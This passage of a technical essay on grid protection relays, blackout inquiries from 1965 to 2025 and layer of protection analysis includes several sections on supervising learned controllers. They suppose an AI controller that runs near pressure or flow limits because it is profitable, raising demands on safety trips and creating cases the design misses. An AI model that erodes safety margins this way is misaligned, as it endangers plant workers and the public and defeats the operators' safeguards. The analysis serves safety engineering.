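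The task force found that the zone 2 and 3 relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. It estimated that if the relays had not tripped the overloaded lines, the lines might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before they heated, sagged and touched something. One smaller line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. The grid would probably have remained stable in the meantime. With 15 minutes or more, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected some customers to save the rest.

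This estimate of the time available is plausible, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have used that time. FirstEnergy's operators had already had an hour since the first of the three lines tripped, and without working alarms they did not understand what was happening. The task force reported that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip might have prevented the cascade. Under-voltage load shedding, which automatically disconnects customers when the local voltage falls too far, could have disconnected that load, but nobody had installed it there.

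NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* put less emphasis on the relays. It judged that the cascade after Sammis–Star would have been "difficult or impossible to stop" with the protection then installed. It therefore looked for causes only in earlier problems, such as the lost alarms and the untrimmed trees, and listed the effects of zone 3 relays for further investigation. This is compatible with the task force's finding, because the task force was asking what would have happened with different relays.

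Settings at power plants also made the blackout worse. Some generators were set to trip when the voltage fell to 90 per cent of normal, or sooner. The task force saw no clear need for this and argued for a threshold no higher than 80 per cent. Other generators tripped before automatic load shedding could restore the balance between supply and load. North-eastern utilities had adopted load shedding based on frequency after the 1965 blackout, and in 2003 it disconnected 10,648 MW of load in New York alone. But each generator that shut down early increased the shortage that load shedding had to cover.

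Other trips helped to stop the spread. Two lines, 177 and 207 miles long, connected western Pennsylvania to New York. A surge of power brought their impedance readings inside zone 1, and both lines tripped immediately, again without a fault. Further trips in New Jersey and northern Ontario finished separating the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of the territory to the south and west kept its power. New England and Canada's Maritime provinces also separated from New York, and most of that area kept its power because its generation nearly matched its load.

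The same separation left New York and Ontario worse off by cutting off power they had been importing. A trip can therefore help the area on one side of a line while harming the area on the other. A general instruction to make relays less likely to trip might have given Ohio's operators more time, but it could also have let the disturbance spread further.

### The relay loadability rules

In February 2004, NERC told the owners of all transmission lines of 230 kilovolts and above to evaluate their zone 3 settings. The task force wanted the review to include important lines at 115 and 138 kilovolts, as well as any zone 2 relays that behaved like zone 3. In Michigan, Consumers Power had already reduced the reach of the zone 2 relays on the lines into one substation from 88 to 55 ohms.

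The lasting result was NERC's standard PRC-023, *Transmission Relay Loadability*, which US regulators approved in 2010. Loadability is the amount of load a line can carry before its relay trips. The standard requires relay settings that reliably detect faults without limiting how much a line can carry or interfering with operators' efforts to save the system. Under its main test, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal four-hour rating, assuming that the voltage is 85 per cent of normal and the current lags the voltage by 30 degrees. An alternative test uses 115 per cent of a 15-minute rating.

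Suppose the line in the worked example has a four-hour rating of 2,000 amperes. Its relay must then tolerate 3,000 amperes at 85 per cent voltage:

Z = 0.85 × 199,000 / 3,000 ≈ 56 ohms.

At a lag of 30 degrees, the relay's threshold is its reach multiplied by cos(80° − 30°), which is about 0.64. The reach must be below about 88 ohms, so the engineers have to lower it from 100. The new reach still covers the two lines' combined 78 ohms, though with less margin. If the second line were 100 miles long, the total would be 90 ohms, and zone 3 could no longer cover all of it. The utility would need other backup, such as a second relay at the far substation. The rule makes the relay more secure, but the utility may have to pay for other equipment to keep the protection equally dependable.

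The rule tests relays at only one angle, so a relay with a reach of 88 ohms would still trip on a 60-ohm reading if the current lagged by 45 degrees. It also covers only steady loading. Many of the later trips in 2003 came from rapid power swings, which NERC addressed in a separate standard, PRC-026.

The test also depends on a correct line rating. In 2003, FirstEnergy gave the Sammis–Star line a normal rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that combines useful and reactive power), while its neighbour AEP and two regional coordinators used 950. The 150 per cent threshold was therefore either 1,965 or 1,425 MVA, and the same relay could pass the test under one rating and fail it under the other.

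### Schemes that split the grid

Some protection acts on a whole region rather than a single line. A separation scheme opens several lines to divide the grid into islands, in the hope that most will keep power. Such schemes have a mixed record. In December 1982, after falling towers cut major lines in the western United States, a scheme designed to form two islands acted late and the grid broke into four. Its backup also failed, because engineers had not anticipated the power flows that occurred. In August 1996, the West lost more than 28,000 MW of load while one of its automatic safety schemes was out of service. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reported that the loss would have been less than 7,200 MW if the scheme had been working.

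The task force also concluded that separation schemes would have been ineffective in containing the 2003 blackout. Splitting the grid could have caused swings as damaging as those it was meant to stop, and no event that afternoon could have triggered such a scheme in time.

On 8 September 2011, a separation scheme completed a blackout in southern California. The blackout began that afternoon when a 500-kilovolt line carrying power from Arizona towards San Diego tripped. The grid should have withstood the loss of one line, but the power shifted onto smaller lines and transformers to the north. Within a minute, overload relays had disconnected two transformers in the Coachella Valley, and more equipment followed. San Diego relied more and more on the lines from the north through the San Onofre nuclear plant.

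About 11 minutes after the first trip, the current on those lines exceeded 8,000 amperes for long enough to trigger the separation scheme at San Onofre, which cut San Diego off from the Los Angeles area. The resulting island, which also included parts of Arizona and Mexico's Baja California, had too little generation and collapsed. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers, and both reactors at San Onofre shut down.

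In their 2012 report on the 2011 blackout, staff of NERC and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that grid companies had not adequately studied or coordinated the effects of their protection systems and automatic schemes. A scheme that protects one route can shift power to another, where a second scheme may then act. Engineers cannot find this sequence by examining either scheme alone. The staff recommended that grid companies study the schemes together and include them in the models they use to plan for the loss of equipment.

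### Hidden failures

Defective relays contributed to other blackouts. A relay defect may have no effect until something else goes wrong nearby. In New York City's 1977 blackout, lightning disabled several lines, and the resulting surge of power tripped another line because one of its relays had a bent contact. In July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and a relay on a parallel line incorrectly tripped that line too. The loss of both lines helped start a blackout across the West.

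The engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp called such defects hidden failures. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (Tamronglak, 1994), a dissertation supervised by Phadke, developed the idea from NERC's annual disturbance reports. It defined a hidden failure as a permanent defect that makes a relay wrongly disconnect equipment as a direct result of another switching event.

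Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, illustrates a hidden failure with the timer in a distance relay. Zone 3 trips only when the impedance is low and the timer has finished. If the timer's contact sticks closed, the relay still doesn't trip under normal conditions, because the impedance is high. But when a distant fault or heavy load lowers the impedance into zone 3, the relay trips at once instead of waiting for closer protection to act. A stuck zone 1 contact is not a hidden failure, because it trips the line immediately and is therefore noticed.

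A hidden failure matters only if a disturbance happens where it can activate the defect. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* calls this area the region of vulnerability. For a stuck zone 3 timer, the region includes the places beyond the line that are within the relay's reach. Tamronglak proposed ranking these regions by how badly a false trip in each would affect the grid's stability, so engineers would know which relays to watch first. In *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996), Phadke and Thorp suggested adding computers to supervise the most important relays and override false trips.

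PSERC (2002), a US university research consortium, describes hidden failures as a natural result of the preference for dependability. Elizondo de la Garza does not count a relay's failure to trip as a hidden failure, reasoning that other protection will eventually clear the fault. The research therefore concentrates on false trips and is not a balanced measure of how protection fails.

The often-repeated figure that relays are involved in 75 per cent of major disturbances comes from Phadke and Thorp's 1996 article, which cites a study of significant disturbances that NERC reported between 1984 and 1988. The article says that relays were involved "in one way or another", which could mean that a relay was defective, was badly set, or correctly cleared a fault but left neighbouring equipment overloaded. The figure is nearly 40 years old. It also does not show how many disturbances better relays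 would have prevented, since relays disconnect equipment in almost every large disturbance.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. Power Magazine's *NERC* reports on a letter from the organisation to the industry, which stated that protection was a causal factor in nearly 45 per cent of the more serious disturbances in 2007 and had contributed to every major disturbance since 1965. Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, counted false trips in three of the five latest major disturbances in the West, a sample too small to support a percentage. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States* (2021) still argues that hidden failures greatly increase the likelihood of cascades. The mechanism is well established, but the share of blackouts it accounts for is uncertain.

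### When the specification is wrong

Elizondo de la Garza includes outdated settings among hidden failures and gives the 1965 blackout as an example. The Oak Ridge definition also includes an "inappropriate setting". The term "hidden failure" fits in one respect, since the danger at Beck was present for almost three years before anyone noticed it. But it groups outdated settings with failures that engineers have to find in a different way.

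A technician can find a stuck timer by testing the relay, because the fault makes the relay depart from its specification. The Beck relay would have passed such a test every day until the blackout, since it tripped at about 375 MW, as specified. The mistake was to keep that setting after the flows had changed. To find this mistake, someone had to compare the setting with the present and expected load on the line, and consider how a trip would affect the other four lines.

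| Trip | Did the device work as specified? | What made the trip harmful or useful |
|---|---|---|
| Beck, 1965 | Yes | Load had grown almost to the setting |
| Millwood West, New York, 1977 | No | A relay had a bent contact |
| Parallel line in Idaho, July 1996 | No | A relay tripped for a fault on another line |
| Sammis–Star, 2003 | Yes | An overload fell inside zone 3 |
| Pennsylvania–New York lines, 2003 | Yes | The split protected areas to the south and west |
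| San Onofre separation, 2011 | Yes | The San Diego island could not support itself |

The 2003 relay settings were wrong for the grid partly because engineers had set each relay to protect a particular line or generator, without considering the whole system. The task force found that the settings in the north-east were not coordinated to limit a cascade, "nor were they intended to do so". Each trip left the disconnected equipment in a state its owner would consider safe, but made the grid as a whole less safe, because a disconnected line's load shifts to other lines.

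Extra relays with the same setting would not have helped at Beck. If reviewers check only whether the relay followed its setting, they may also miss this kind of error. They also need to ask whether the trip helped the system and, if it did not, who has the authority to change the specification. On an interconnected grid, the answer may involve several companies.

This qualifies the argument that engineers need not repeat their proof when they change the controller. A proof that a relay trips at 375 MW would remain valid, but 375 MW might no longer be a sensible setting. Like the boiler controller that let the pressure drift towards its limit, a learned controller on a grid could use up the margin within days of retraining if heavier use of one route proved cheaper. Before putting the controller into service, its operators would therefore need to compare the new pattern of flows with the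 relay settings and include those settings among the limits it must respect. They would also need to simulate the loss of a line under the new pattern, because the first trip at Beck was harmful mainly through its effect on the other four lines.

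## Protection in blackout inquiries since 2016

In the 1965 and 2003 blackouts, the most harmful settings were on transmission-line relays. Since 2016, inquiries have found that many of the decisive trips occurred at generators. Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into alternating current. Each inverter has protective limits in its software, and a large grid contains many thousands of inverters. Manufacturers and grid rules give groups of them similar limits, so one disturbance can push a group past its limits within seconds.

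Ride-through requirements in grid rules are meant to prevent this. They list conditions in which a generator must stay connected, such as a sudden drop in voltage that lasts less than a specified time. Outside those conditions, the owner may set the protection to suit the machine. A ride-through requirement therefore sets a minimum level of security, in the protection engineer's sense. Bialek (2026) notes in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that engineers have worried mainly about low voltage and much less about high voltage.

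### South Australia, 28 September 2016

Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres an hour struck South Australia on the afternoon of 28 September 2016. The Parliament of South Australia (2017) heard that two of them damaged 275-kilovolt lines 170 kilometres apart at almost the same time. Three lines tripped, and the faults caused six voltage disturbances in two minutes.

The wind farms kept running through the first disturbances, but their control systems counted each one and cut output once the count reached a preset limit. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO, the Australian market operator, as finding that nine wind farms reduced their output by 456 megawatts (MW). Power from neighbouring Victoria surged in over the Heywood interconnector to replace the lost output, the interconnector tripped, and all of South Australia lost power. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*,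 AEMO concluded that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had kept generating.

AGL, one of the owners, replied that its wind farms had performed according to their design, the generator standards and their licences. All its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. AGL's reply is compatible with AEMO's conclusion. A test with one simulated fault would have found nothing wrong, because the counter matters only when faults come in quick succession. Such a limit makes sense for a single turbine because repeated shocks can damage it, but the same storm's faults counted towards the limit at all the wind farms.

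AEMO reported before the end of 2016 that several wind farms had already changed their settings to ride through more disturbances. It was still consulting owners and manufacturers about how the settings affected the grid, which suggests it had known too little about them before the storm.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost most of its output, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, and some small local generators disconnected. National Grid ESO, which then operated the British grid, put the combined loss at 1,131 MW, more than the 1,000 MW of automatic reserve it was holding. The frequency fell so fast that another 350 MW of small generators disconnected.

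These generators had loss-of-mains protection. As Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains, its purpose is to shut down part of a local network safely when that part becomes isolated from the rest. A generator that keeps an isolated section live can endanger repair crews. One type of relay trips when the frequency changes too fast, because a small island can't hold its frequency steady. But losing a large power plant also makes the frequency change fast, and it does so across the whole country at once. Just after such a loss,

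rate of change = (50 × power lost) / (2 × stored energy).

The 50 is the grid's normal frequency in hertz, and the stored energy is the kinetic energy of all the spinning machines on the grid. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) gives the relays' old setting as 0.125 hertz per second. If the machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds, a loss of 1,000 MW changes the frequency at exactly that rate, and a loss of 1,131 MW changes it at 0.14 hertz per second, which exceeds the setting. When the relays disconnect another 350 MW, the rate rises to 0.19, which can trip relays that had not yet acted.

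Wind and solar plants contribute little stored energy, so the setting becomes easier to reach as they replace spinning machines. When the grid stores 150,000 megawatt-seconds, a loss of 750 MW is enough to reach it. These relays, like those at Beck in 1965, had a setting that suited an earlier grid.

Engineers knew this before the outage, and a programme to raise the setting to 1 hertz per second (0.5 for thermal plants) was already under way. On the example grid, a loss of 8,000 MW would be needed to reach 1 hertz per second. The higher setting makes the relay more secure but less dependable, since it may miss a real island where local generation happens to match demand. The programme was slow because it involved changing or replacing relays at a great many small sites. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* reports that Ofgem, the energy regulator, recommended a review of the replacement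 timetable.

Current±'s *Blackout investigation* reports Ofgem's estimate that the small generators together lost between 1,300 and 1,500 MW over the whole event. They lost at least 500 MW of that in the first second because of loss-of-mains settings, and more than 200 MW tripped when the frequency reached 49 hertz. The figures are rough because local network companies had little detailed monitoring of these generators. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall in frequency by disconnecting customers. Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* reports that over a million customers lost power.

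### Chile, 25 February 2025

Protection on a single line can still black out a country. On 25 February 2025, nearly 99 per cent of Chileans lost power after both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line tripped. Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile* reports that the line was carrying about 1,800 MW.

The line had differential protection, which compares the current entering the line with the current leaving it. The two match on a healthy line, and a difference indicates a fault. The relays at the two ends exchange their readings over a communication channel, and they must compare readings from the same instant. If the timing is wrong, a healthy line shows a false difference:

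false difference = 2 × current × sin(180° × frequency × timing error)

On a 50-hertz grid, a timing error of 1 millisecond creates a false difference equal to 31 per cent of the line's current, and an error of 5 milliseconds creates one of 141 per cent.

The grid's operator, Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (2025), traced the failure to the control and communications behind this protection. The line's owner, ISA InterChile, told the operator that the protection acted unexpectedly at 15:15:41, while the relays were resynchronising during an attempt to recover the channel. AméricaEconomía reports that staff were on site trying to restore the channel and that the operator believes the trip should not have occurred. These facts are consistent with a timing error but do not prove one.

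A second circuit can carry power when the first one trips, but here both circuits tripped together because they had the same model of relay and the relays on both were resynchronising at the same moment. A second set of relays would not have prevented the trip if, as is usual, either set could open the breakers.

The grid operator commissioned a separate inquiry into the spread of the failure, led by Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile. According to a press report by Peña, the regulator brought charges against the operator's board and eight electricity companies.

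### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Two months later, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, less than 90 seconds after the first generators tripped. According to Bialek, the blackout affected 55 million people. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose.

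The voltage rose because the grid had too much reactive power. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 80 Mvar at full current. It absorbs a net 20 Mvar, which helps to hold the voltage down. At half the current, it absorbs only 20 Mvar, so it supplies a net 40 Mvar.

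Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power too, but in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In Portugal, all but the smallest wind and solar plants helped to control the voltage. Spain relied on conventional power stations for that, and several of them absorbed less than the grid operator had asked for. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025.

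In the half-hour before the blackout, power flows and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. Investigators traced the first to inverter controls in southern Spain. In the second, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. This left less current on each line, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. By 12:32 the swings had stopped, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was below 420 kV, within its limits.

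Over the next minute, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, adds that smaller plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were tripping. Three larger losses followed, which ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) places as follows:

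- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW of solar generation disconnected near Badajoz.
- Between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected across five provinces.

These losses totaled 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. Each one removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the current on the lines carrying their output. Both effects raised the voltage, which brought more plants to their limits. If the plants had been absorbing 20 Mvar for every 100 MW, the three losses alone would have removed about 400 Mvar of absorption.

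The voltage then climbed steeply in southern Spain and in Portugal, where no generator had tripped until then. At 12:33:19, the peninsula's grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe's. Two seconds later, protection opened the alternating-current lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading, much as the trips between Pennsylvania and New York had in 2003. A direct-current link to France, which operators had switched to constant power during the swings, kept exporting until 12:33:24.

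### How many trips were premature

Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV in most of Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so some could legally disconnect at a voltage that was permitted on the grid.

Some disconnected sooner. The panel found overvoltage settings below the required values and some relays that tripped with no delay to let a brief spike pass. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements.

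The loss near Granada began at a transformer that several plants shared. The voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was an acceptable 417.9 kV, according to an article in Modern Power Systems based on the panel's earlier factual report. But the relay was measuring the 220-kilovolt side, where the voltage had exceeded the relay's setting. A plant connected this way may be able to withstand the voltage and still lose its connection because the shared transformer trips first. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel's remedy is to check that shared equipment can withstand as much as the most capable plant connected through it.

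The other two losses are harder to judge. The panel could not establish what caused most of the trips in the last group. Bialek attributes the 727 MW near Badajoz to overvoltage, while the factual report gave no known reason. An instrument there recorded 435.4 kV as the first line tripped, but the trip may have affected the reading. The panel also struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies. Premature trips clearly contributed to the blackout, but the evidence does not show how much of the 2,010 MW they account for.

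The companies involved disagree about what this means. In a review that the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, EPRI treats overvoltage trips as a symptom of poor voltage control and notes that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the grid, asked for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections, and after the final report it insisted that it "did not fail". In April 2026, Spain's regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies.

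The panel's findings give more weight to voltage control. Its simulations showed that more reserve equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Correct settings would have prevented some of the early trips, but the voltage might still have reached the level at which generators were allowed to disconnect.

### Why load shedding could not help

Automatic load shedding, which responds to falling frequency, operated as designed in Spain and Portugal between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, after many generators had tripped and left the grid short of generation. However, disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because their equipment had been absorbing reactive power and the lines carried even less current without their demand. The same type of protection worked in Britain in 2019 because the grid's main problem was a shortage of generation.

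Bialek reports that leaving the customers connected would not have saved the grid. More spinning machines to steady the frequency would not have saved it either, according to the panel's simulations, because the generators were disconnecting too fast. The grid needed something to lower the voltage. About 42 per cent of Spain's capacity in shunt reactors, which lower voltage, was still unused at 12:32, but operators had to connect the reactors by hand and did not have time. In France, about half of these reactors can connect automatically.

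Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. The panel also recommended automatic reactors, the usual European voltage limit of 420 kV, and high-voltage ride-through for small solar systems. It also wanted grid companies to investigate every unexpected generator trip, much as PRC-004 requires for misoperations in North America. Such investigations might have exposed some of the wrong settings earlier, since EPRI found that overvoltage had frequently disconnected Spanish generators before the blackout.

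Two more European inquiries reported in 2026. In North Macedonia, a blackout began at 04:59 on 18 May 2025, when demand is low and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the grid had been running above its 420-kilovolt limit and all the transformers between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks had tripped. The transformers could replace one another only while the voltage stayed below their limits. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes the growing overloads that followed to an unexpected fall in generation a couple of minutes later.

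| Event | What the devices detected | Did they obey their settings? | Were the settings right? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2016 | Repeated voltage disturbances | Yes | No, they allowed too few ride-throughs | Several wind farms raised the number |
| Great Britain, 2019 | A fast fall in frequency | Apparently | No, they suited an earlier grid | Ofgem called for a review of the replacement timetable |
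| Chile, 2025 | An apparent fault during resynchronisation | No, the trip was unexpected | No known setting error | The regulator charged the grid operator's board and eight companies |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage, where the cause is known | Yes at Granada, unclear for most trips | Some were too low or had no delay | Spain began to let renewable plants control voltage |

### When many devices share a limit

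Whether a cascade grows depends on how closely the settings lie together and on how much each trip disturbs the rest. Suppose 100 plants have overvoltage settings spread evenly between 420 and 440 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 0.1 kV. There are five settings per kilovolt, so each trip causes on average 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 more. Those cause 0.25 more, and so on, and the total from one initial trip is

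1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 trips.

If all 100 settings lie within 4 kV, there are 25 per kilovolt, so each trip causes 2.5 more, and the cascade continues until nearly every plant has disconnected. In real grids, voltage varies from place to place and some relays have delays, but the condition for a runaway is similar in that one trip must cause, on average, more than one other.

Spreading the settings slows a cascade, but the plants with the lowest settings will trip needlessly on ordinary days. Giving every plant the same high setting avoids those trips, but all the plants may disconnect together if the voltage reaches that setting. Reducing the disturbance from each trip is better because it helps wherever the settings lie. Plants that control voltage do this by absorbing more reactive power when a neighbour disconnects. In the example, halving the voltage rise to 0.05 kV would cut further trips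 from 2.5 to 1.25, which is still enough for a runaway, so the settings would also need some spread.

Control systems can also act together, even when no protection trips. The panel warned about solar plants that cut their output rapidly when electricity prices turn negative. A hundred plants run by copies of one learned controller would receive the same price and would probably respond at about the same time. An action gate that limits each plant to a change of 5 MW a minute would still let them cut a combined 500 MW in a minute, about as much as Spain's large wind and solar plants did just before the first big trip.

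Testing one copy would not reveal this. Bialek writes that engineers understand single inverters well, but not the behaviour of thousands connected to one grid. In 2021, for example, voltage oscillations appeared and disappeared without apparent reason in northern Scotland, where wind farms dominate. Operators of many copies would need to simulate them together and limit both the change in each plant's output and the combined change. They would also need to know the protection settings of nearby equipment. In Spain, neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor most of the rooftop systems that tripped.

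## How much risk a protection layer removes

Chemical plant designers have to estimate how often protection will fail when it is needed, and most use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, trace the method to procedures that several companies developed in the 1990s and to a 2001 textbook. They think engineers have since carried out several million of these analyses.

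### Multiplying the layers

LOPA analyzes one accident scenario at a time. The scenario starts with an initiating event, such as a failed control loop, and becomes an accident only if every independent layer fails to stop it. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed.

Suppose the control loop on a pressurised chemical vessel fails dangerously once in ten years. A pressure trip, with a PFD of 0.01, should then cut off the heat. Behind it is a relief valve with a PFD of 0.1. The expected number of accidents is

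0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years. Engineers also run the calculation backwards, as Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes. They choose a target frequency for the accident and work out the PFD that the trip must achieve.

IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for instrumented protection, sorts these requirements into safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission, defined each level on two scales:

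| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Under the standard, an analyst may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10^-5 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. If the control system also serves as a protection layer, for example by turning down a burner, the analyst may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Anyone who wants to claim more has to build and maintain the control system as a safety system.

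Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, says in its podcast on the standard that the assumed failure rate is pessimistic for most control loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, more than operators usually see. The host, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, accepts the figure anyway, partly because plants often change control loops without a formal review. That reason applies even more strongly to a controller that engineers keep retraining. But the rule only limits how low a failure rate an analyst may assume, and is not evidence that a learned controller will cause trouble as rarely as once in 11 years.

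LOPA is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and Bridges and colleagues complain that many users take PFDs from a published list without checking them against their own equipment. This can cause large errors, as with relief valves. Several companies found that the valves themselves failed on 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands, but the chance that someone had left a shut-off valve beside them closed was 1 to 4 per cent, despite a tag meant to keep it open. Standard SIL calculations also omit the chance that staff leave a trip bypassed or miscalibrate several sensors. Bridges and colleagues warn that a function calculated as SIL 3 may perform at SIL 1 in the plant.

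### When demands become frequent

The simple multiplication works only when demands are rare. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that demands on the vessel's trip arrive at random, an average of *D* times a year. The trip fails at a rate of λ a year, and nobody notices the failure until the next test or demand. Technicians test the trip every *T* years and repair any fault they find.

If the trip fails *u* years after a test, it stays broken for the remaining *T* − *u* years. The probability that at least one demand arrives in that time is

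1 − e^(−D(T − u)).

The failure is equally likely at any moment between tests, so the average of this probability over the whole interval is

1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT).

Multiplying by the failure rate gives the hazard rate, which is how often per year a demand finds the trip broken:

H = λ [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)].

The formula counts one event per failure, because the event reveals the fault and someone then repairs it. It also assumes that λT is small and that every test finds every fault.

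When demands are rare, the expression in square brackets is close to DT/2, so

H ≈ D × λT/2.

The factor λT/2 is the trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFD), since a fault lasts half a test interval on average. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts this formula to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test interval.

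If λ is 0.02 a year and *T* is one year, the PFD is 0.01, as in the vessel example. With a demand every ten years (*D* = 0.1), H is about 0.001 a year. Suppose a learned controller runs close to the pressure limit because this is profitable, and reaches the limit every week (*D* = 52). H then rises 20-fold, to about 0.02 a year. More frequent demands would hardly raise it further, because a demand already follows almost every failure of the trip before the next test.

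In *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, King warns against using the short form in such cases. For a trip that fails 0.04 times a year and faces 100 demands a year, the short form gives two hazardous events a year, far more than the number of trip failures. The error can also make companies buy more protection than they need. King describes a drum at an oil and gas plant whose pressure trip faced about 22 demands a year. The short form gave a requirement of SIL 2, but SIL 1 was enough. Frequent demands are unusual in this industry, though. In a small survey King collected, they affected 8 of 273 safety functions.

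The vessel's trip counts as SIL 1 on either scale, whether demands come every ten years or every week. But with weekly demands and the same relief valve, the accident rate is 0.002 a year, 20 times the original figure. To bring it back down, the trip would have to fail only once in 1,000 years, which requires SIL 2. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) explain in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that a SIL 2 function with more than one demand a year must also keep working after any single hardware fault, although the standard accepts a single set of hardware when demands are rarer.

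Testing the trip more often is a poor way to lower H. At 52 demands a year, technicians would have to test it about every 11 days to halve H. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, raising the demand rate from 2 to 20 a year raises the required number of tests from about 4 to 36. They consider testing many times a year unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment, so they suggest counting successful trips as tests. This would save work but would not lower H in the formula. A successful trip shows that the device worked that day, but if the trip fails, the relief valve is the only protection left.

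### Demands the design does not cover

The levelling-off applies only to demands that a working trip can handle. Suppose the trip misses a fraction *s* of demands even when it is in perfect order. The pressure may rise faster than the valve can close, or one part of the vessel may overheat while the pressure stays normal. These events add *sD* to the hazard rate, and this part grows in proportion to the number of demands. With *s* = 0.001, the yearly rates are:

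| Demands a year | Trip is broken | Demand outside the design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 52 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| 365 | 0.020 | 0.365 | 0.385 |

The design gap accounted for about a tenth of the hazard when demands were rare, but it accounts for nearly three-quarters when they occur weekly. Testing doesn't help, because the trip passes every test, as the Beck relay would have before the 1965 blackout. Making the trip more reliable doesn't help either. Engineers have to reduce the number of demands or add protection that detects the cases the design misses.

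### The demand rate belongs to the controller

A plant's records show how often its protection acted under the old controller. A learned controller may raise *D* by approaching the limits more often, because the most profitable operating point often lies near one. If it is still exploring, it also tries commands whose effects it has not yet learned, which tends to raise *D* further.

The same behaviour can raise *s*. Designers choose trips by imagining how the equipment, the operators and the existing controller might go wrong. A controller that combines heating, feed and cooling in unfamiliar ways can create demands the designers did not consider, so the old value of *s* may no longer apply. Retraining can change both numbers again.

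HSE advises designers to account for failures of an ordinary control system that can raise the demand rate on protection. IEC requires designers to state the demand rate they assume for each safety function, and operators to check it against the actual rate. For a learned controller, that check matters from the first day. If the assumed rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of a demand in the first month is less than 1 per cent, so even one would strongly suggest that the assumption is wrong.

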